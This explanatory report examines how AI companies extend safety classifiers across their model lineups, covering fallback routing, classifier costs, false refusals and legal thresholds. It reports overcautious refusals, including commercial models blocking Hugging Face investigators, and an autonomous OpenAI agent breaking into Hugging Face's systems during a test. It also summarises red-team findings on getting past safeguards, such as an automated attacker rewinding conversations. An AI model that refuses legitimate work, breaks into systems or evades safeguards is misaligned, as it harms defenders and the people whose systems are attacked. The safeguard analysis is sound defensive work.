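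Finding out which safeguards a particular Claude model has takes some work, because the biology filters are described in the system cards and their summaries, while much of the detail on cybersecurity is in help pages that change. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* covered only Opus and Sonnet models. By October, the company had replaced its single level of verified access with three tiers and extended some cybersecurity safeguards to Haiku 5.5.

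OpenAI openly withholds some details of its safeguards. The GPT-5.6 card gives only a summary of an internal report on them, because the full report contains information that might help attackers. OpenAI keeps some of its biological threat scenarios private for the same reason, but shares them with selected outsiders. Four private testing companies spent more than a month attacking the safeguards before launch, and could see the monitor's reasoning and how the classifiers labelled their attempts. OpenAI also published the UK institute's unflattering results in its own card, which is some evidence of good faith.

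These are good reasons to keep secret the exact wording of a policy or the score at which a classifier blocks an answer, but weaker reasons to leave out how well the monitoring works on each model. OpenAI chose the test cases, ran the tests, and published one combined figure for three models with different layers of safeguards. If the system catches noticeably less on Luna, readers cannot tell from that figure, though anyone worried about the least protected model would want to know. Without separate figures, readers have to trust that the safeguards match each model's abilities.

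OpenAI has already disclosed that Luna has no probes, and attackers can learn much of the rest by experiment. This weakens any objection from OpenAI that separate figures would show attackers which model to try. If exact numbers are too sensitive to publish, a company could give them to an independent tester, who would publish only whether each model met a stated minimum.

Outsiders who run their own tests can see that a request was refused, but often can't tell whether the refusal came from the model's training or from a filter. Getting an answer doesn't prove that nobody is monitoring, because account checks may act later. Small tests are especially weak evidence. In Sunglasses' *ANTHROPIC CVP — RUN 3* (2026), Haiku 4.5, then Anthropic's smallest model, handled all 13 test prompts safely. A model that failed on one prompt in five would still pass such a test about once in 18 tries.

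The same problem makes it hard to tell from outside tests how Google, xAI and Meta divide their safeguards. The McGill audit's result for Meta AI covers only one app, and FAR.AI tested no small Grok or Gemini models. Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored similarly in Scale AI's comparison, which could mean that Google gave both the same filters, or that it used no filters and relied on similar refusal training.

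## What happens when a blocked request is passed to a weaker model?

Since June 2026, when Claude Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic has often passed it to a less capable Claude model, which answers instead. This fallback, as Anthropic calls it, makes false alarms much less annoying for harmless users, but it also sends the most suspicious requests to a model with weaker safeguards.

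### How fallback works

At launch, Fable's classifiers openly covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. When they flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice about the switch. The conversation then stayed on Opus until the user switched back. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so a search result or an attached file can trigger a switch even when the user's message is harmless.

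By default, developers get a refusal labelled with its category. They can resend the request to Opus themselves or have Anthropic's servers do it. In their developer guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn that every request has to include the fallback instruction, so a "retry" button that a developer forgot to update may still produce refusals. If fallback is on and a classifier stops Fable partway through a streamed answer, the user keeps the text so far and Opus continues from there.

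In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. Other published rates look very different. Those in the table come from Anthropic's system card and a DeepLearning.AI article, *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, which collected independent testers' experiences.

| Sample | Share that Fable's safeguards flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions, early data | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a mix of ten tests | about 8% of tasks |
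| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line coding | 20.9% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks | about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |
| ExploitBench, attacks on a browser component | 407 of 410 trials |

These figures are consistent because most people rarely ask about viruses or software exploits, whereas the tests are full of science and code. The 95% figure is an average over all users, and a biologist or security researcher should expect a figure much closer to those at the bottom of the table. The average is also out of date. When Fable returned on 1 July after its suspension, it had a new classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic has since changed the biology safeguards too, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that this substantially reduces false positives.

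### Why not simply refuse?

The best argument for fallback is that most of the people it affects have done nothing wrong. Fable's wide safety margin blocks many harmless requests, and a refusal would leave those users without an answer.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, measured the effect of this fallback on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's classifiers blocked, the two models together got 93.18% right. When Vals AI counted each block as a wrong answer, the score fell to 55.56%. Blocking these questions makes nobody safer, because they are only exam questions.

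Fallback also lets a company make its flagship's classifiers stricter. If a false alarm means the user gets a slightly worse answer rather than none, the company can tolerate many more false alarms. Anthropic says it accepted overly broad biology safeguards so that it could release Fable sooner. But a company may feel less pressure to fix a bad classifier when users still get an answer from the weaker model.

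### Is the second model safe enough?

Passing on a dangerous request is safe only if the second model can't do the dangerous thing, or if its own safeguards are good enough to stop it. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 alongside Mythos 5, which shows what Fable could do with its safeguards off:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% |
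| Complete the steps of an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine (average share) | 78% | 40% |
| Find a flaw in open-source software and use it to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Opus is far worse than the stronger model at building a finished exploit, so an attacker who wants one gets much less help when a classifier sends the request to Opus. But Opus is nearly as good at reproducing known flaws, so sending those requests to it withholds very little help.

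The weaker model's safeguards are much easier to get past. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to make each model complete short hacking tasks. It had up to 400 turns and could rewind the conversation whenever the model blocked it. The attacker completed 5% of the tasks with Fable and 57% with Opus 4.8. Many of the tasks were simple and some had legitimate uses, so the 57% figure doesn't measure serious harm. Still, if it is safe to send hacking requests to Opus, that is mostly because Opus has limited hacking ability.

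Fable was suspended in June after Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic investigated and found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, and that even the small Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique on Fable more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Opus can then do the work that Fable was blocked from doing, unless its own safeguards stop it.

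Anthropic would reply that it meant to withhold only the abilities that Fable has and weaker models lack. Opus 4.8 was already on sale, so an attacker could have used it directly, and Anthropic concludes that Fable adds no uplift in cybersecurity. This is a reasonable defence of releasing Fable, but it doesn't establish whether Opus 4.8 had enough safeguards.

How much risk fallback adds depends on what blocked attackers would otherwise do. Let p₁ be the chance of getting past the flagship's safeguards and H₁ the harm that follows, with p₂ and H₂ for the weaker model. Let s be the share of blocked attackers who would try the weaker model on their own. If the flagship simply refuses, the risk per attacker is

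p₁H₁ + (1 − p₁) × s × p₂H₂.

Fallback sets s to 1 because it automatically sends everyone the flagship blocks to the weaker model. The invented figures used earlier were a 0.01 chance and a harm of 100 for the flagship, and a 0.5 chance and a harm of 10 for the small model. With these figures, the risk under fallback is 1 + 4.95 = 5.95. If the flagship only refuses, the risk is about 3.5 when half the blocked attackers switch to the small model by themselves, and 5.95 when all of them do.

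So fallback makes no difference with determined attackers, and adds risk only from people who would otherwise have given up. The weaker model accounts for more than four-fifths of the 5.95. Halving its chance of a break would lower the total to about 3.5, while halving the flagship's would lower it only to about 5.5. A company that relies on fallback should therefore put much of its safety work into the model that receives the blocked requests.

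The formula doesn't account for the possibility that the two models may work on the same task. On ExploitBench, Fable's classifiers triggered after an average of 27 turns, so Fable had already done some work. Anthropic reports that Fable made no progress on its cybersecurity tests when the classifiers blocked it outright, which suggests that the early turns aren't worth much to an attacker. But those tests didn't have Opus continue from Fable's notes. Jones and colleagues found that a strong model and a weak one can achieve much more together than separately, so the handover itself would be worth testing.

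### When the second model improves

In June, Anthropic's rule was to send requests that Fable blocked to the most recent Opus model. In September, Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* that, according to Anthropic, the new model matches Fable 5.1 "on most work". Under the June rule, a hacking request that Fable blocked would then have gone to a model nearly as capable.

By October Anthropic had replaced the rule with separate ones for each subject, which it sets out in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*:

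| Model the user chose | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Building frontier AI models | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | An Opus model answers | An Opus model answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Anthropic still passes blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. It now passes blocked biology requests to Opus 5, even though Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8. Its reason is that Opus 5 remains less capable than Fable at long research projects that could produce dangerous discoveries. The safety of a fallback model depends on how good it is at the particular thing Anthropic wants to withhold, so it can be excellent at other things. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports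 that Opus 5 beats Fable 5 on tests of office work and of reasoning about images.

Using an old model for blocked requests has drawbacks. Anthropic can't retire Opus 4.8 without finding a replacement, and attackers may get more out of it as their tools improve. Security researchers also fall further behind other users each time the flagship improves. Anthropic will probably have to move hacking requests to a newer model eventually, and that model will need either better safeguards or deliberately limited hacking abilities.

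Opus 4.8 has its own classifiers. If they also block the request, it is not passed to another model, and the user can only reword it or, for some professional work, apply for verified access.

OpenAI's retry option for GPT-5.6 lets the user decide whether to retry a blocked request on another model. This keeps s below 1 in the formula, since an attacker who doesn't retry gets nothing. But it is harder for OpenAI than for Anthropic to argue that the second model is too weak to matter, because OpenAI rates even Terra and Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity. If the retry goes to Luna, which has no probes, the other layers have to stop whatever the probes on Sol would have caught.

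### The safeguards that users couldn't see

Fable launched with a fourth set of safeguards, which worked in secret against people using it to build frontier AI models. According to the original system card, in a passage quoted by thezvi, Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals or making small changes to its parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The 0.03% figure is sometimes quoted alongside the 5% of sessions, but it covers only this restriction. Fable itself still answered the affected requests, but was deliberately made to answer them less well. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) incorrectly describes this as a silent switch to a less capable model.

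The policy drew fierce criticism. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing.

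A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others, but it kept the restriction. Its terms already forbid customers from building competing models, and it told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it also wants to stop America's adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. The software developer Simon Willison would prefer Anthropic to drop the restriction.

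Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with few false positives.

A notice does help an attacker, who learns that a particular wording failed and can keep changing it until one works. Anthropic tells users on its help page that editing their previous message often helps when they switch back to Fable. But a harmless researcher needs the notice more than the attacker does. Without it, they may blame a bad answer on their own idea, or publish an underestimate of Fable's ability. Nobody could tell whether they were among the 0.03%, so the low figure was little comfort.

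At launch, developers paid nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before Fable began its answer. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic now charges for such requests in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, but not in cybersecurity. The charge is unlikely to stop a serious attacker. At Fable's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (word fragments), a thousand blocked requests of a thousand tokens each would cost $10.

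### Which model did the testers test?

Fallback makes it harder for outsiders to measure a model. A chart in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* puts the fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming test, at 100%, so a ProgramBench score listed under Fable's name would depend heavily on Opus.

Testers scored fallback answers in different ways. Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers as part of Fable's result, and the combination ranked first on its index. Vals AI published scores with and without fallback. Its overall index barely changed, from 75.14% with fallback to 74.92% without, even though scores on science questions collapsed. Agents' Last Exam reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks Fable finished alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over.

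Falling back to a weaker model can lower a score by more than the mix of the two models would predict. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable, which fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials, scored 84.3%, below the weighted average of about 87%. The flagged tasks may have been harder than the rest, or switching models partway through a task may itself hurt performance. The gap is also small enough that chance may explain part of it.

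Even finding out which model answered requires careful checking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log entry, not in the answer. When developers use Anthropic's servers for fallback, later turns may go directly to Opus with no marker in the text, so Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record for every turn.

The right score depends on the question. A customer choosing a model wants the blended score, because it reflects what they will get. Someone assessing how dangerous the underlying model could be needs a score from a version without the classifiers, which the public can't use. Someone testing the safeguards should report both whether Fable blocked the request and what Opus then did with it. All of these scores need a date, since Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time.

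### Sending sensitive conversations to a stronger model

OpenAI has also moved conversations in the opposite direction. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI had found in tests that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

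Passing a blocked request to a weaker model reduces the danger when someone wants a working exploit, because a model that is bad at writing exploits gives them less help. But a person in distress needs a model that notices what is happening and responds well, and a less capable model may be worse at both.

A more capable model isn't automatically better at conversations about suicide and self-harm. Sol and Luna scored almost the same on OpenAI's August self-harm test, so moving a user from Luna to Sol would have made little difference on that measure. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, had got worse in some ways at these conversations, though changes to the instructions in the Claude app largely fixed this. A company that routes people in crisis to another model should choose the one that handles such conversations best, which may not be the most capable one.

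Some conversations trigger both kinds of routing. Suppose a distressed user asks how toxic a household chemical is. A biology classifier may flag the question as toxicology and route it to a weaker model, while a system that detects distress would route it to a stronger one. The user is probably not trying to build a weapon, so the company should prioritize the signs of distress and have whichever model answers withhold the toxic dose.

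## What does it cost to protect every model?

To catch dangerous requests, a provider has to check all its traffic, and nearly all of it is harmless. The checks use computing power, can slow answers, and block some people who have done nothing wrong. The provider also has to build and test safeguards in advance, and repeat part of that work for each model. The computing cost has fallen steeply since 2025, so it is now a weaker reason for leaving a small model unprotected.

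### Two generations of classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed figures for two generations of its classifiers. The first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer as it was generated. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless requests.

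Each classifier judged only half of the exchange, so an answer written in coded language could look harmless to a classifier that had not read the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

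Anthropic then cut the cost with a cascade. In the final version, a probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's, and refuses if the result is too high.

A cascade saves money because its first check, an inexpensive probe, can wrongly flag some harmless requests. The second classifier usually clears them, so Anthropic can set the probe to flag freely. The probe adds little computation because it uses signals the model has already computed. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

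They compared four designs:

| System | Computing (first system = 100) | Serious breaks per million attack attempts | Refusals per million ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 380 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 360 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 500 |

Anthropic's headline claim is that the final system uses 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier, which uses the most of the four systems. Compared with the first system, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to computing if it ran on the traffic of Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 was a large, expensive model, and the percentage would be higher for a small one.

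To test the systems, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against the final system, the testers found one serious jailbreak and none that worked on all eight questions.

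That is encouraging, but it is hard to measure a rate from one event. If the final system had been as weak as the first, there would still have been about a 12% chance of seeing at most one serious break in this many attempts. Anthropic also replaced four of the questions and changed the rewards between the two tests. The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of text classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

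Google found similar savings in cybersecurity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products. The paper notes that checking everything a model handles with an equally capable model could double the cost. In the paper's cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and sends only the doubtful ones to Gemini. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than having Gemini check everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

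A probe alone is an inadequate substitute for the full cascade. When Google had a model disguise attacks as stories, its chosen probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. A provider that put only a probe on its cheap models would save very little more than with the full cascade and would lose much of the protection.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports a much higher figure, with safety reasoning reaching 16% of total computing in some recent launches. That adds about 19% to the computing used for everything else. OpenAI often uses more computing and stricter policies at launch, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. It also used the same kind of monitor to check images and video step by step. Anthropic's 1% covers only text about a few kinds of weapon, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's system is wasteful. Protecting a model in more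 subjects will probably add more than 1% to computing.

### Why the same classifier weighs more on a cheap model

A text classifier of a given size costs about the same to run whichever model wrote the text, so its cost is a larger share of a cheap model's price.

Suppose a classifier costs $0.50 for every million tokens that the model writes. The table compares this with four prices, which are assumptions chosen to resemble those of Claude models from Fable 5 down to Haiku 4.5. The last column uses a cascade instead. Its first stage costs $0.02 per million tokens and passes on 5.5% of traffic, as in Anthropic's trial, so the total is

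$0.02 + 0.055 × $0.50 = $0.0475.

| Model | Assumed price per million output tokens | Classifier on all traffic | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | 1% | 0.095% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | 2.5% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | 5% | 0.48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5 | 10% | 0.95% |

Either way, the protection takes ten times as large a share of Haiku's price as of Fable's. But a provider might well hesitate to spend 10% of a model's price on protection and would hardly notice 0.95%.

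A model's price has to cover research, staff and any profit as well as the cost of running it. If running a model costs half of what customers pay, the classifier's share of the running cost is twice the percentage in the table. The example also leaves out the text that a model reads, which a classifier has to read too. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that this text makes up the vast majority of what a model processes.

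The assumed $0.50 may also be too low. The same study estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost, which would be $2.50 on the $10 price. At that rate, checking everything would cost half of the $5 model's price, while the cascade would cost about 3%. So the case for a cascade on small models is stronger if classifiers cost more than the example assumes.

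The cascade is this cheap only when most traffic looks harmless. If a security company's work sent half its requests to the second stage, the cost in the original example would rise from $0.0475 to $0.27, or more than 5% of the cheapest model's price. A provider could cover that cost for a few customers, but it might have to charge more for a specialist model whose users all do such work.

Safeguards add proportionally the most computing when the classifier is as large as the model it protects. Anthropic built its second-stage classifier from Haiku 4.5, so running it on all of Haiku 4.5's own traffic could roughly double the computing. If a probe passed on only 5.5% of traffic, the classifier would add closer to 5.5%. Without a probe, Anthropic could use the cascade of two text classifiers. The first is about a third as large as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade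 would add about 43%. (These are rough upper estimates, because reading text usually takes less computing than writing it.) Small models therefore gain the most from a probe, but Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, doesn't have one.

### Building and testing safeguards for each model

A probe works for only one model, unlike a text classifier. To build one, a provider runs examples through the model, trains the probe on the resulting signals, sets the score at which the probe flags an exchange, and then tries to evade it.

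Training a probe can take fairly few resources. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their examples, and using more didn't improve the probe. They could also train several versions at once. A provider can reuse the examples for its next model, since only the signals the probe reads change.

Google had more trouble with long documents. A simple probe, which averages its score over the whole text, missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long inputs. Training on long inputs largely solved this but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues found it cheaper to have the probe look for the most suspicious short stretch of text. The probe they chose missed 3% of these attacks after training only on short inputs. A company can reuse such a design for its other models, although it still has to train and test each new probe.

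Testing can cost much more than training. OpenAI spent 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip, looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million. OpenAI doesn't break the total down by model.

Unlike the cost of running a classifier, this cost doesn't grow with traffic. Spread over 100 trillion output tokens, $1.4 million is 1.4 cents per million tokens. Spread over one trillion, it is $1.40, or 28% of the price of a model that sells for $5 per million output tokens. Fixed costs are therefore a problem for models that few people use, which are not always the cheap ones. A small model that is the free default in a popular app easily has enough use to justify its own probe and a long round of tests. An old model with few customers left probably doesn't, especially if the provider will retire it within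 weeks.

Human testing also takes a long time to repeat. If a provider served thirty models and gave each the 1,700 hours of attacks that Anthropic's final system received, the testing would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. The provider shouldn't have to repeat all of it, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a system's robustness depends mainly on the classifier and much less on the model behind it, so a thorough test of a shared text classifier on one model should be a good guide to its performance on another.

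Every product still needs some testing. Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks even when the classifier worked. A provider that serves an old model through separate software could have such a bug only there. Checking for these bugs takes much less work than another 1,700 hours of attacks, so a small budget for old models doesn't justify skipping it.

A company can also do less work in advance by using more computing on each request. OpenAI's reasoning monitor reads the written policy each time it judges a conversation, so OpenAI can change the policy without training a new classifier. The monitor needs more computing and time than a trained classifier, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. OpenAI has released two open-weight models that work the same way as its internal monitor.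 A smaller provider can therefore get a monitor without building one, although it still has to write a policy and pay to run the model.

### Delay

Safeguards can also make users wait. How long they wait depends partly on whether the check happens before the answer, alongside it or afterwards.

The most cautious method is to finish checking a request before the model begins to answer. A provider can avoid much of the wait by running the check while the model is still reading the request. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain that a separate classifier needn't delay the first word if it is much smaller than the model. A Haiku-sized classifier can probably finish before a large Opus model starts to answer, but it has no such speed advantage over another Haiku.

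Checks on the answer have to keep up with the model as it writes. A probe can score the text as the model writes it, but a separate classifier is always at least one step behind, so the provider has to hold back a little text until the check finishes or show the user some of it before then. When OpenAI's probes pause an answer that turns out to be harmless, the user may notice a short interruption.

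OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning monitor separately from the conversation, so the user doesn't have to wait for the check. In a long project, OpenAI may still be able to intervene before the user has everything they need, but a check that runs afterwards is much less useful when a single answer does the damage.

If a check adds 0.2 seconds before the first word, a reasoning model that normally takes five seconds to start answering would take 4% longer, which few people would notice. A fast model that normally starts in 0.4 seconds would take 50% longer. The delay also adds up over repeated calls, so an agent that makes 100 calls in a row would take 20 seconds longer. Customers often choose a small model because it is fast, so they would have good reason to complain.

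A cascade also reduces delay. If only 5.5% of requests wait for the second check and the rest are barely delayed, the average delay falls from 0.2 seconds to about 0.01. People whose work often sets off the first stage still often wait the full 0.2 seconds, and they are also the most likely to have a harmless request refused.

### False refusals

Anthropic's first classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests, or 3,800 per million. The new system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 500 per million, in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, but the two figures come from different measurements. Anthropic's own version of the older design refused 730 per million when measured for the new study, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The new system saved computing but refused somewhat more requests than the exchange classifier or the cascade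 of two text classifiers, which refused 380 and 360 per million.

Even 500 refusals per million requests is a lot when few people are trying to do harm. Suppose that ten in every million requests seek help with a weapon, and that the system catches all ten. The other 490 refusals, 98% of the total, are mistakes. An accurate classifier alone can't prevent this, because dangerous requests are so rare.

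Blocking harmless requests matters more to the choice between full coverage and proportionate protection than the computing bill does. If a very weak model enables a hundredth of the harm that the flagship does, the same filter blocks as many harmless requests per million on both but prevents far less harm on the weak one. Cheaper classifiers would reduce the computing bill without changing this imbalance.

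The mistakes are concentrated among people who work on sensitive subjects. Kramár and colleagues tested their classifiers on ordinary coding requests and on harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks:

| Classifier | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | Harmless security questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% |
| Google's chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.7% |

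This is partly deliberate. When they chose the score at which a classifier flags a request, they counted a mistake on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question. A company with many ordinary users has good reason to choose this weighting, but it means more refusals for security researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did.

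A provider can reduce some false refusals by training the model better. On harmless requests about advanced biology, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% and GPT-5.5 about 8%. In the GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Luna each refused about 1%, and Terra about 2%. Along with this improvement, OpenAI reports a slight decline in safety on the accompanying misuse tests. But the cheapest model improved as much as the flagship, and these trained refusals don't require a separate classifier. Customers who stay on an older model still face its higher rate of false refusals.

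In July 2026, false refusals hindered Hugging Face's security team as it investigated an attack. An autonomous AI agent had broken into the model-sharing site and moved through its systems over a weekend. The team had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine, according to LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité*, and tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. Kumari reports in *Decoded* that the models' safeguards repeatedly blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers.

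Hugging Face completed the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords and other attack data inside Hugging Face. It now advises others to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an incident.

The attack turned out to come from OpenAI's models, during a test for which the company had switched off some of their safeguards. So the attacker had fewer restrictions than the people responding to it. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, argues that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage when attackers can still get capable models. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst, told CNA that AI companies should keep their safeguards but control more carefully who gets which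 abilities.

OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but approval after an attack comes too late to help with the first response. Anthropic aims to approve applicants to its lowest tier within two days, but even that wait could have taken up most of the weekend in which the intruder was moving through Hugging Face's systems. Security teams can apply in advance, though a small company may not know it needs to until a model refuses to help.

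If a provider put its flagship's cybersecurity filters on every model, switching to one of its weaker models would not help a team in this position. The team would have to find another provider or, like Hugging Face, use an open-weight model.

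## Do laws and company safety frameworks cover every model?

The European Union and three American states have laws about the most powerful AI models, and the largest AI companies have published safety frameworks. Most of these rules cover only some of the models a company serves. Coverage usually depends on how much computing was used to train the model, its measured abilities or the size of the company.

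The choice matters most for small models that a company makes from large ones. For example, a hypothetical company with several billion dollars in annual revenue might train its flagship with 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, then train a small model on the flagship's answers (a form of distillation) with only 8 × 10²⁴, under 2% as many. The small model might be worse than the flagship at most things but still contain enough information about virology to give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon.

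Training compute is a convenient trigger for safety rules because a company can estimate it in advance and nobody has to run dangerous tests to check it. Distillation weakens the link between training compute and ability, because a small model distilled from a flagship also benefits from the compute used to train the flagship.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, a model gets this status if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it on other criteria, such as its number of parameters or the size of its training data.

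The EU AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or expecting to reach it, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. Meta's refusal to sign the voluntary code of practice doesn't exempt its models, because the threshold is in the Act itself.

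The invented small model's own training falls just short of the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cover models made from larger ones. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a distilled model's total includes the computing that went into the original. The same applies to quantized models, which store their parameters less precisely to cost less to run. Adding the flagship's computing brings the small model's total to about fifty times the threshold.

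The Act's systemic-risk rules probably cover the small model, because it would be strange to count the same model's computing one way for general-purpose status and another way for systemic risk. But the legal summary discusses whether a small model counts as general-purpose, which is a lower bar than systemic risk, so a company might dispute this reading.

If the flagship's computing didn't count, the Act could easily miss the small model, because a model with only some of the flagship's abilities doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission could still designate it, but several of the criteria measure size, and a small model looks harmless by those measures.

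Old flagship models are an easier case because the amount of computing used to train them doesn't change. The presumption still applies after they fall behind the most advanced models, as they soon do, unless the provider successfully contests it.

Customers who fine-tune a model rarely take on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they do so only if their training takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, and even then they only have to document their changes. For the invented flagship, a third would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, far more than an ordinary customer would use.

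### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with SB 315, which has much the same definitions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three states call a model above the threshold a "frontier model" and place the most duties on frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

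| Law | Training threshold (operations) | Company size for the fullest duties | Small models distilled from large ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | 10²⁵ | None | The original's computing probably counts |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue | No separate rule |
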